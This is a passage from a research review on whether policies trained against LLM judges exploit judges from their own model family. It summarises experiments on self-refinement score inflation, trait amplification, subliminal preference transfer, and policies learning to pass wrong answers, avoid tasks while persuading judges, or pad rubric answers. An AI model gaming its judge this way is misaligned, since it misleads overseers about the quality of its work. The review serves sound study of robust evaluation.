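Some of the new passes may have been deserved, although Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording that hid the model's failures. In another case, the same kind of judge failed a model that had correctly explained why a clause was invalid, because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. Adding that phrase would correct an unfair verdict. Whether or not the new passes were deserved, the model's wording moved towards the judge's taste and the model became no better at finding defects.

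The case doesn't show that the judge's taste is specific to its model family. All the models came from one proprietary family, so there was no unrelated judge for comparison. The favoured terms may have come from the human reviewers' categories, in which case a judge from any family might reward them. The test sets were also small, with fewer than 20 cases each. If the result comes from one set, the increase represents about ten answers. That is still well beyond normal variation, since repeating a test typically changed the result by no more than one case.

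The speed of the change may not carry over to reinforcement learning either. An optimiser that reads the judge's verdicts can infer the judge's tastes and apply them to every answer at once, whereas GRPO can reinforce only wording that the policy already produces.

### Early studies of self-refinement

Two studies from 2024 found a similar gap between scores and quality when a model repeatedly revised its own text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models produce text, criticise it and revise it for up to ten rounds. In the translation task, a score of 0 meant a perfect translation and −25 meant one with many serious errors. A graduate student also scored samples of the Yoruba-to-English translations from the start and the end. The table shows how far each model's scores exceeded the student's:

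| Model | Overrating at the start | Overrating after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores for the translations did not measurably improve. In one example, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but left a serious mistranslation in place. Its own score for the sentence rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

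The gap could have grown without self-preference. The system kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If the scores contain random errors, this rule tends to keep versions that the model happened to overrate, so the average overrating would grow even with an impartial judge. Best-of-n selection has the same problem.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) provide a useful control in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays for five rounds, with the same model as author and judge. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while human annotators' scores levelled off and fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

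Pan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the history of earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If a preference for its own phrasing had caused the inflation, GPT-3.5 should have overrated the essays in this test too. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Shared context therefore mattered more here than a shared model.

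This is mildly reassuring for ordinary training, where the judge usually reads a single answer without its history. But neither study trained a model, so neither could show a preference building up in a policy's parameters.

### When repeated training strengthens a trait

Roe and colleagues tested whether repeated training makes an existing trait stronger. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then trained them with several rounds of DPO. In each round, the preferred answers came from the newest model and the rejected answers from the original one.

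Whether the trait grew depended mainly on which model each round started from. When training continued from the newest model, the trait grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes until it reached an extreme. When every round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly didn't grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate with a large set of examples, and in that case the trait stopped growing after the second round.

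This difference makes sense because a restart discards the model's parameter changes and passes on only its answers. Continuing from the newest model keeps those changes and pushes further in the same direction. It also moves the reference for the KL penalty each round, so the penalty limits the change within a round but not the total change. The earlier example of two equally good phrasings showed the same difference between a fixed and a moving reference.

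Imitation training gave much weaker results. When models trained on their predecessors' answers without rejected alternatives, traits usually persisted or faded. When models trained instead on documents written by their predecessors, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth in these settings often disappeared after small changes, such as adding two examples or using a different random seed.

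A judge that looks only at overall quality might miss that a trait is growing. In most DPO runs where the optimistic trait grew, GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as coherent. In an example with the mystical trait, however, sentences had become much shorter by the fourth round, and the text had turned into strings of repetitive reassurances. The range of likely continuations widened at first as the trait grew, so low variety is not a reliable early warning.

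These experiments always preferred the newest model's answers, instead of using a judge to choose. That rule acts like a judge whose preference for a trait never weakens, whereas real judges may stop rewarding a trait once it becomes extreme. The experiments therefore show how far a constant preference could push a model, but not whether a same-family judge has such a preference. The set-up in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is the kind more exposed to this drift, because each round continues from the latest model.

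### A taste that travels through scores alone

Earlier research on "subliminal learning" found that a model can acquire another model's preferences by training on text the other model generated, even when that text is just a list of numbers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass on its preferences when the policy trains only on text it generated itself.

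The policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of either invented words or numbers with two decimal places. For the judge, Kim and Choi took a copy of the policy's starting model and gave it a liking for one animal, either with an instruction, such as "You love elephants", or by fine-tuning it on 400 examples. The rules banned animal names from the lists.

The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the whole list, not a verdict the judge wrote. GRPO trained the policy for 80 steps, comparing eight lists per prompt, with a KL penalty of 0.04.

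Training of this kind changes a policy in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. Kim and Choi therefore ran it in pairs. Both runs started from the same parameters and used the same prompts, but their judges liked different animals. Before and after training, the researchers measured the policy's preference margin, the average log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second on 40 test items. They calculated transfer as:

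S = ½ × (change in margin under the first judge − change in margin under the second judge)

In one set of Llama runs with number lists, one judge preferred sloths and the other preferred lemurs. Over eight pairs of runs, the margin in favour of sloths fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. The smaller fall shows that the sloth judge held up the policy's preference for sloths relative to the lemur judge (S = 0.089, another difference of differences). Without that comparison, the fall of 0.59 would suggest that the sloth judge had turned the policy against sloths.

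The full experiment had 48 combinations of policy, judge type, list type and animal pair. Kim and Choi excluded two because the starting policy broke the list rules too often. They established transfer in 17 of the other 46, using a threshold at which about 5% of positive findings should be false, and one more fell just outside it. All 18 effects went in the judge's direction, and six involved number lists. Ten effects remain significant under a stricter correction that allows for any kind of dependence between the tests.

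These effects are small. S ranged from 0.011 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations. At S = 0.035, the odds between the two animals' names differ between the runs by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one run gave the names equal probability, the other would give the judge's animal about 51.7% of their combined probability.

One test gives strong evidence that the difference in scores causes the transfer. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and split the reward into a part the judges shared and a part that differed between them. When they removed only the differing part, S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one combination and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, though the policy still moved about as far from its starting point. Doubling the differing part didn't reliably increase the transfer.

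### The four stages

A taste has to pass through four stages to affect the policy's answers, and it can fail at any of them.

The first condition is emission, meaning that a judge's liking for its animal must change its scores. Judges with different animals must therefore disagree about the lists more than judges with the same animal do, and they did in 45 of the 46 remaining combinations. When the lists contained invented words, judges favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. For lists of numbers, a judge's preference for larger or smaller values shifted with its animal.

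The second stage is absorption. Making a list more probable changes the model's parameters, which also slightly changes the probabilities of other text, including animal names. The taste can transfer only if the lists that the judge favours are also lists whose reinforcement raises the policy's preference for the judge's animal. For the first training step, approximately:

change in S ∝ sum over all lists of d × k

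Here d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list, and k measures how strongly reinforcing that list pushes the policy towards the first animal. This invented example compares judges that are copies of the policy with judges from another family:

| List | k | d, copies of the policy | d, another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | +1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
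| C | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| D | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum of d × k | | 0.4 | 0 |

The second pair of judges disagree with each other as strongly as the first pair, but about the wrong lists for this policy, and their effects cancel.

The third stage, transfer, depends on the small pushes adding up while the policy and its lists keep changing, which doesn't always happen. The direction of the push late in training matched the final result in only 51 of 102 recorded pairs of runs. When Kim and Choi extended one experiment to 160 steps at a constant learning rate, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end. A persistent preference can therefore have less effect after longer training, contrary to what simple accumulation would predict.

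The last stage is the policy's behaviour, which may not change even if the probability of a name in a test sentence does. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two of them. Measured as half the difference between runs, the shifts were only 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

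Less benign tastes can also transfer this way. In 12 further combinations, the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the paired judges preferred polite, gentle or neutral ones. The policy still wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, six combinations showed transfer, four towards the judge's taste and two away from it. When the policy answered questions about its own manner, its probabilities shifted towards the judge's taste at some point in training in three of the 12 combinations, by at most one percentage point. Every judge was a copy of the policy's starting model.

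### Why a different judge had little effect

Kim and Choi repeated the animal experiments with judges from the other family, so that a Qwen judge scored the Llama policy and a Llama judge scored the Qwen policy. They also tried larger judges from both families in eight combinations where they had established transfer. The values below are average S, with the more precise results weighted more heavily in the first column:

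| Judge | All 46 combinations | Eight selected combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the policy | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Other family, similar size | 0.002 | |
| Same family, 8 billion parameters | | −0.007 |
| Other family, 8 billion parameters | | 0.012 |

The other family's judges showed the animal preference in their scores about as strongly as the policy's own model did. Emission appeared in 45 of 46 combinations. But on the same lists, the difference between their sloth and lemur scores, for example, barely correlated with the same difference for the policy's own model. The correlation was at most 0.12 for every alternative judge, including the larger ones from the policy's own family. The judges had the same preference, but it raised their scores for different lists, as in the invented example.

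No combination with a different judge met the criterion for transfer, but this doesn't rule out an effect. For judges from the other family, the 95% interval ran from −0.001 to 0.005, which allows an effect up to about a third as large as the same-model average. The paired comparison suggests a real difference between same-model and other-family judges, but its interval just includes zero when every combination counts equally.

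The results for the larger judges are less certain because the comparison covers only eight combinations. It also uses only cases where the policy's own model had already shown transfer, which makes a lower result under any other judge more likely. Even so, the larger same-family judges passed on the taste no better than the unrelated ones. For this kind of hidden taste, using the same model as judge and policy seems to matter more than using two models from the same family.

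A preference may not transfer from judge to policy even when both use the same model. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that mentioned both animals in the same words and differed only in which one the judge should prefer. These judges learned the preference but showed it less strongly when scoring the policy's lists. The original transfer did not recur in three combinations tested with Llama.

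Despite these results, an unrelated judge may still be able to change a policy's phrasing. The hidden taste did not transfer between families because the models attached it to different lists. But a visible habit, such as using "dear" or a standard legal phrase, is the same feature whichever model reads it, so any judge that consistently rewards the habit could teach it to the policy. The experiment provides slight evidence of this. All the judges favoured the letters in their animal's name, and among the Qwen policies that wrote invented words, this shared cue helped predict which combinations leaned slightly towards the other family's judge.

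An ordinary judge also scores very differently. The log-probabilities in Kim and Choi's experiment were precise enough to rank all eight lists, and transfer still occurred when they kept only the ranking. A yes-or-no verdict would discard most of that ranking. An ordinary judge might therefore transfer less of a hidden taste, although the experiment didn't test this.

The reward was the judge's log-probability. For judges with an animal instruction, the shared part of that reward was almost identical to the starting policy's log-probability, so training mostly rewarded the policy for what it already tended to write. In some Llama runs with fine-tuned judges, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.124 to 0.072 between steps 50 and 80. With a judge from the other family, entropy stopped falling at 0.083.

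In those runs, the unrelated judges narrowed the policy's choices less but sometimes moved it further from its starting point. When the policy wrote invented words, unrelated judges with an animal instruction typically produced 1.5 to 2 times as much KL divergence as the policy's own model did. With fine-tuned judges, they produced 0.6 to 0.95 times as much.

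## Does a judge from another family prevent the exploitation?

A judge from another family does not reliably prevent a policy from exploiting it. In the experiments so far, policies learned to get wrong answers past both related and unrelated judges, and a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones mattered more than its family. An unrelated judge may still reduce the exploitation somewhat. None of these experiments ran a clean test, which would train policies from several families against judges from each of those families.

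### Self-play on school mathematics

In Zhou's self-play study, Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. DPO then trained the model to prefer passing answers to failing ones. Zhou ran two rounds of this process with each of three random seeds.

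Zhou also had a program compare each final answer with the correct number. The results never appeared in a prompt or influenced training. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge-truth gap (the pass rate minus accuracy) was already 0.51 before training and ended at 0.735, so self-play added only about 0.23.

On a subset of 128 test questions, Zhou had the frozen original judge score the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the increase was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average and looked like clean solutions, but their arithmetic was wrong.

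In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the correct number and kept everything else the same. The judge-truth gap moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

Accuracy was low by design. Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept, which limits how large the gap can get. If a is the policy's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f is its false-positive rate, then:

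pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t) ≤ 1 − a

No judge can pass more than 100% of the answers, so the gap can reach 0.80 at 20% accuracy but can't exceed 0.16 at 84%. This limit applies to any judge, so it isn't evidence of how judges behave. In the experiment, self-play with reasoning suppressed brought the gap to 0.735 out of a possible 0.79. When the policy could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the policy started at 89%, the gap stayed slightly below zero.

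The rise to a 94% pass rate was therefore seen in a policy that answered only 20% of questions correctly. A policy working on problems near the limit of its ability would also get many of them wrong.

### Do unrelated judges accept the same wrong answers?

If the policy had learned a trick that works only on its own family, judges from other families should reject its new errors. Zhou tested this by having four other judges score the same policy's answers from before and after self-play. These are the results for the run with the mildest effect:

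| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: before | After | Share of remaining room | Correct answers accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (gave the reward) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

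The middle column shows each rise divided by the largest possible rise. For example, the Gemma judge already accepted 76.4% of wrong answers, so its rate could rise by at most 23.6 points, and it rose by 15.4.

The judge that gave the reward was the most affected, but that would be likely whatever its family. The other four judges are a better test of whether family matters. If family were the deciding factor, scores from the two larger Qwen judges should have risen by a larger share of the possible increase than scores from the Gemma and Llama judges. Gemma's scores rose by a larger share than those of either Qwen judge, and Llama's by a much smaller share. With only one judge from each unrelated family, the difference between Gemma and Llama may reflect those particular models rather than their families.

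The Llama judge's false-positive rate also makes its result look better than it was, because after self-play the judge accepted fewer correct answers too. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 27 points to 8, which gives a policy little useful guidance. That gap is no better than Qwen3-8B's 10 points and worse than Qwen3-14B's 17.

Self-play also created new shared errors. After training, the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before. Of these, 117 had been rejected by all three judges before training.

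A model trained against a Gemma judge can learn errors that a Qwen judge also accepts. Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B in both roles. In three of five runs, the Gemma judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, with no change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation. A Qwen3-4B judge then scored answers from two of the inflated runs, and its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. On answers from one of the runs without inflation, the Qwen judge's rate stayed at about a third.

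### Training against a Llama judge

Scoring finished answers with an unrelated judge shows which errors it would miss, but a policy trained against that judge might learn different errors. Zhou therefore also trained the Qwen3-4B policy with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The final judge-truth gap on the subset of 128 test questions was 0.40, averaged over three runs. The self-judge's gap was 0.61 on the same subset (0.735 on the full test set), so replacing the judge reduced the final gap by about a third.

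Most of that difference probably existed before training. If the Llama judge accepted right and wrong answers on the subset at the same rates as on the full test set, its gap would have started at about 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the self-judge. Training would then have added about 0.14 with the Llama judge and 0.17 with the self-judge. These rough estimates suggest that the Llama judge helped mainly by being stricter from the start and was not much harder to exploit.

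Llama-3.1-8B was also strict with its own answers. When Zhou used it as both policy and judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers but 48% of Qwen's. This is the opposite of self-preference, unless Llama's mistakes were easier to spot. Self-play inflated Llama's scores less than Qwen's, so one policy judged by itself can be safer than another judged by an unrelated model.

A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. In a separate test without training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose among them. The gap here is the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs minus the share that passed hidden tests:

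| Judge | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (wrote the programs) | 0.588 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

Under strict instructions, the Llama judge passed too few of the programs it chose. With a small change in wording, it had the largest gap in the table. A ranking of judge families based on one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

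### Qwen policies against judges from three families

The most systematic comparison of judges keeps everything in training the same except the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Both policies first learned from 2,000 GSM8K worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The frozen judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and answered whether the final answer was right. The reward was the judge's rescaled preference for "Yes" over "No". GRPO ran for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

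Two measurements matter here. The first is the judge's AUC before training, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second is the depth of exploitation. Wang set a threshold for each judge so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training, then calculated:

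depth = (false-positive rate − starting false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − starting false-positive rate)

This is the same share of remaining room as in the table of re-scored answers. Wang averaged it over steps 101 to 150. These are the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy:

| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of exploitation | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
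|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.834 | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.673 | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.989 | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.853 | 89% | 21% |

Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the policy exploited Qwen, the one from its own family, least. The depth of exploitation was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Replacing the 7B Qwen judge with either of the other two would have made the exploitation worse.

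Average accuracy in mathematics rose by no more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were at fault for its smaller gains. The smaller policy had no clear gain even with those rewards. Its flat accuracy under the best judge therefore doesn't show that the judge failed, although its collapse under the weakest judges is still striking.

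### Family or strength?

The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the order of the three families by AUC matches their order by depth. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the pairings as independent, although several share a judge or a policy.

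Comparing judges with similar AUCs helps separate strength from family. The table below rearranges Wang's results in this way, with each judge's AUC in brackets after its depth:

| Policy | Qwen judge | Llama judge | OLMo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, stronger judges | 0.816 (0.844) | 0.673 (0.842) | 0.853 (0.829) |
| 0.5 billion, weaker judges | 0.975 (0.740) | 0.834 (0.762) | 0.989 (0.759) |
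| 1.5 billion, weaker judges | 0.965 (0.677) | 0.802 (0.697) | |

At similar AUCs, the same-family judge has no advantage. The policies exploited the Llama judges less deeply than the Qwen judges in all three rows, by 0.14 to 0.16. If relatedness caused this, the policies should also have exploited the OLMo judges less than the Qwen judges, but they exploited them slightly more. The differences are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between the weaker Llama and Qwen judges with the smaller policy is 0.01 to 0.27. So the best same-family judge probably led because it was accurate, and any harm from relatedness is smaller than the difference between a good judge and a mediocre one.

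The question can't be settled with this design because every policy was a Qwen model. The 7B Qwen judge may have done well because Qwen2.5 models are good at mathematics, in which case it should also be hard for a Llama policy to exploit, but only a run with a Llama policy could test that. Both policies had also just been trained to imitate GSM8K's solutions, which may have made their writing less like a Qwen judge's and weakened any preference for familiar text. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, the comparison of 7B and 8B judges used only the smaller policy, and each pairing had two to four runs.

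Experiments within one family also show that the judge's strength matters. In each of the three families, the larger judge was harder to exploit, though for Llama and OLMo the two sizes came from different releases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics against a frozen, weaker Gemini judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% under ground-truth rewards, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising and its verdicts became less closely related to the truth. Making the judge even weaker sped up the exploitation.

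How quickly a policy exploits a judge seems to depend more on the judge's own accuracy than on how much more capable it is than the policy. Wang compared the 0.5B policy under the 3B Qwen judge with the 1.5B policy under the 7B Qwen judge. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy, yet the depth of exploitation reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 under the 7B judge. However, across all 12 pairings Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its lead, and very few pairings had a policy larger than its judge.

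### What the policies learned from each judge

Errors learned under one judge may be no more likely than ordinary errors to fool another judge. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B score wrong answers that policies had learned to get accepted by the Qwen judges. Before the policies were trained, the Llama judge accepted about half of their wrong answers. It accepted answers learned under the 1.5B Qwen judge at a similar or lower rate, with a depth of 0.05 for the smaller policy and below zero for the larger one. Answers learned under the 3B and 7B judges reached depths between 0.07 and 0.36. These results fit the re-scoring results from the self-play study, where the Llama judge used only 17% of its remaining room.

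But this didn't make the Llama judge safe to train against. Policies trained directly against Llama-3.2-3B exploited it to depths of 0.80 and 0.83. They had found a different set of errors, or a different way of presenting them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that policies first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Changing the judge's family changes only the second rate, which could go up or down.

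The policies' answer format also changed under the Llama-3.2-3B judge. They had initially been trained to end with four hash signs and the number, but they moved to writing "The answer is" and the number, a style common in Llama models. In the two runs with the larger policy, the share of answers in the old format fell to 0.2% and 29%. All eight runs under the 3B Qwen judge kept the old format in at least 93% of answers. In one of the Llama runs, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format, compared with 81% of those in the old format.

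This looks like a Qwen policy adopting the habits of an unrelated judge's family, but other explanations are possible. The reward didn't require any format, and the old format also disappeared under OLMo-2-7B and under a small judge from the newer Qwen3 series. Wang did not measure whether the policies' text became more familiar to Llama models in particular. The result is consistent with the earlier inference from Kim and Choi's experiments that an unrelated judge can pass on a visible habit even if it can't pass on a hidden preference.

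### Better results for unrelated judges without training

The strongest evidence in favour of unrelated judges comes from selecting answers without training a policy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with checkable answers, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model, the solver, writes answers until another accepts one. The benefit, called verifier gain, is:

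gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 9 points.

For the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's reasoning models, the gain was largest when the judge came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This held whether Lu and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the solutions' content or by using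 the probability the judge assigned to each solution. These results fit the earlier evidence that familiar text and shared mistakes both make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and all the models in their DeepSeek family were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. Some of the "cross-family" pairs were therefore closely related, so the comparison could understate the advantage of an unrelated judge.

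Differences in solver accuracy could exaggerate the advantage. If a solver is already right 90% of the time, the gain with the first judge in the example would be only 6 points. A strong model that checks itself always checks a strong solver, while its average over other families includes weaker ones. Strong models also often check their work as they solve a problem. Qwen3 models showed signs of this in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a second check by the same model may find little more.

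Selection without training also gives the solver no chance to adapt. An unrelated judge may catch more of the solver's existing mistakes, but during training the solver can learn which mistakes that judge accepts. In Wang's experiments, the Llama judge accepted errors learned under the Qwen judges at most moderately more often than ordinary errors, but training the solver directly against it raised its false-positive rate from about 50% to 91%.

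### Open-ended tasks

In practice, judges are mostly used for tasks without an answer key, where only another judge or a person can check the scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, kept the judges' family the same and varied the policy's, the reverse of Wang's design. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on general requests with Qwen3 judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stood in for human judgement, both supplying the scores that the judges learned to imitate and evaluating the trained policies.

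All three policies learned to get high scores from the judges that scored immediately, while the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Having a judge from another family did not protect the Llama policy. Larger judges only delayed the problem, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

The policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but inspection showed that the Llama policy had learned to avoid the task while persuading the judge that it had responded well. The same behaviour fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on this benchmark, so the most effective exploit came from the policy that was from a different family than its judge.

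This is only a weak test of whether the judge's family matters. All the judges had learned gpt-oss-120b's scores, and the reasoning judges had also learned from its written reasoning, so their scoring may have been closer to gpt-oss-120b's than to an ordinary Qwen model's. This training also explains how an exploit learned against a small Qwen judge could work on gpt-oss-120b. The exploit's success with GPT-4.1 is more worrying, because it shows that a high score from a held-out judge doesn't prove that a policy has improved.

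The study also complicates the case for choosing a judge by its accuracy. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on finished answers slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). The two judges had very different effects in training, and neither produced a trustworthy policy. Wang's measure of accuracy predicted exploitation fairly well among judges that answered in the same way, but it may not do so among judges that work differently.

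When policies train against a rubric, a stronger unrelated judge helps considerably. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, so neither came from the policy's family. Every 25 steps, the researchers found the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its judge. They then measured how many of these a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected, giving more weight to important criteria:

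| Judge in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge gave about seven times as many undeserved passes, but both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. One common mistake was passing an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. Each set-up had only one training run.

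Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had also considered Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only candidate judge related to the policy. On 37% of all the medical criteria, it gave a pass where the panel's majority did not, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini and 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Because all the answers came from a Qwen model, it may have been lenient towards its own family or towards all models, but either would have made it a poor choice of judge.

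Even a strong judge from another family can't make up for a bad rubric. After a policy was trained against GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material even when its judge applied the criteria correctly.

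## Do rotation, panels or a judge that answers first work better?

Making the judge give its own answer before it uses the policy's answer works best, but only on tasks that the judge can solve and whose answers a program can compare. Panels reduce the errors that differ between judges but not those they share, and their results in training are mixed. Rotation should work much like a panel with less compute, but no published experiment appears to have trained a policy while rotating judges from different families.

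### What averaging can remove

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus two errors. All judges share one error, which has a standard deviation of s across the policy's answers. The other is particular to the judge's family and has a standard deviation of f. If the family errors are independent of each other and of the shared error, averaging the scores of K judges from K families leaves:

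spread of the error = √(s² + f² ÷ K)

With s = f = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the spread is 0.071 for one judge, 0.061 for two and 0.058 for three. It never falls below 0.05, however many families the panel includes.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives this formula and uses it to put an upper bound on how much best-of-n selection can overrate the answer it picks. Under the paper's assumptions about the distribution of errors, the winning answer's average score exceeds its true quality by at most the spread times √(2 log n), plus any leniency that applies equally to every answer. For 16 answers, the bound is 0.17 with one judge and 0.14 with three, and it approaches 0.12 as more judges are added.

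They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates confident answers by 0.1, the scores look exactly as they would if those answers were 0.1 better. Disagreement between judges reflects only their separate errors. A unanimous panel may therefore be right or share a mistake, and only outside evidence, such as an answer key, can show which.

The formula treats family errors as random, but a same-family judge's error may favour the policy's own habits. If a Qwen judge adds 0.06 to the scores of answers with Qwen-like phrasing and two unrelated judges add nothing, the panel's average score for those answers still rises by 0.02. Replacing the Qwen judge with a third unrelated judge would remove this bonus, provided the new judge didn't also favour that phrasing.

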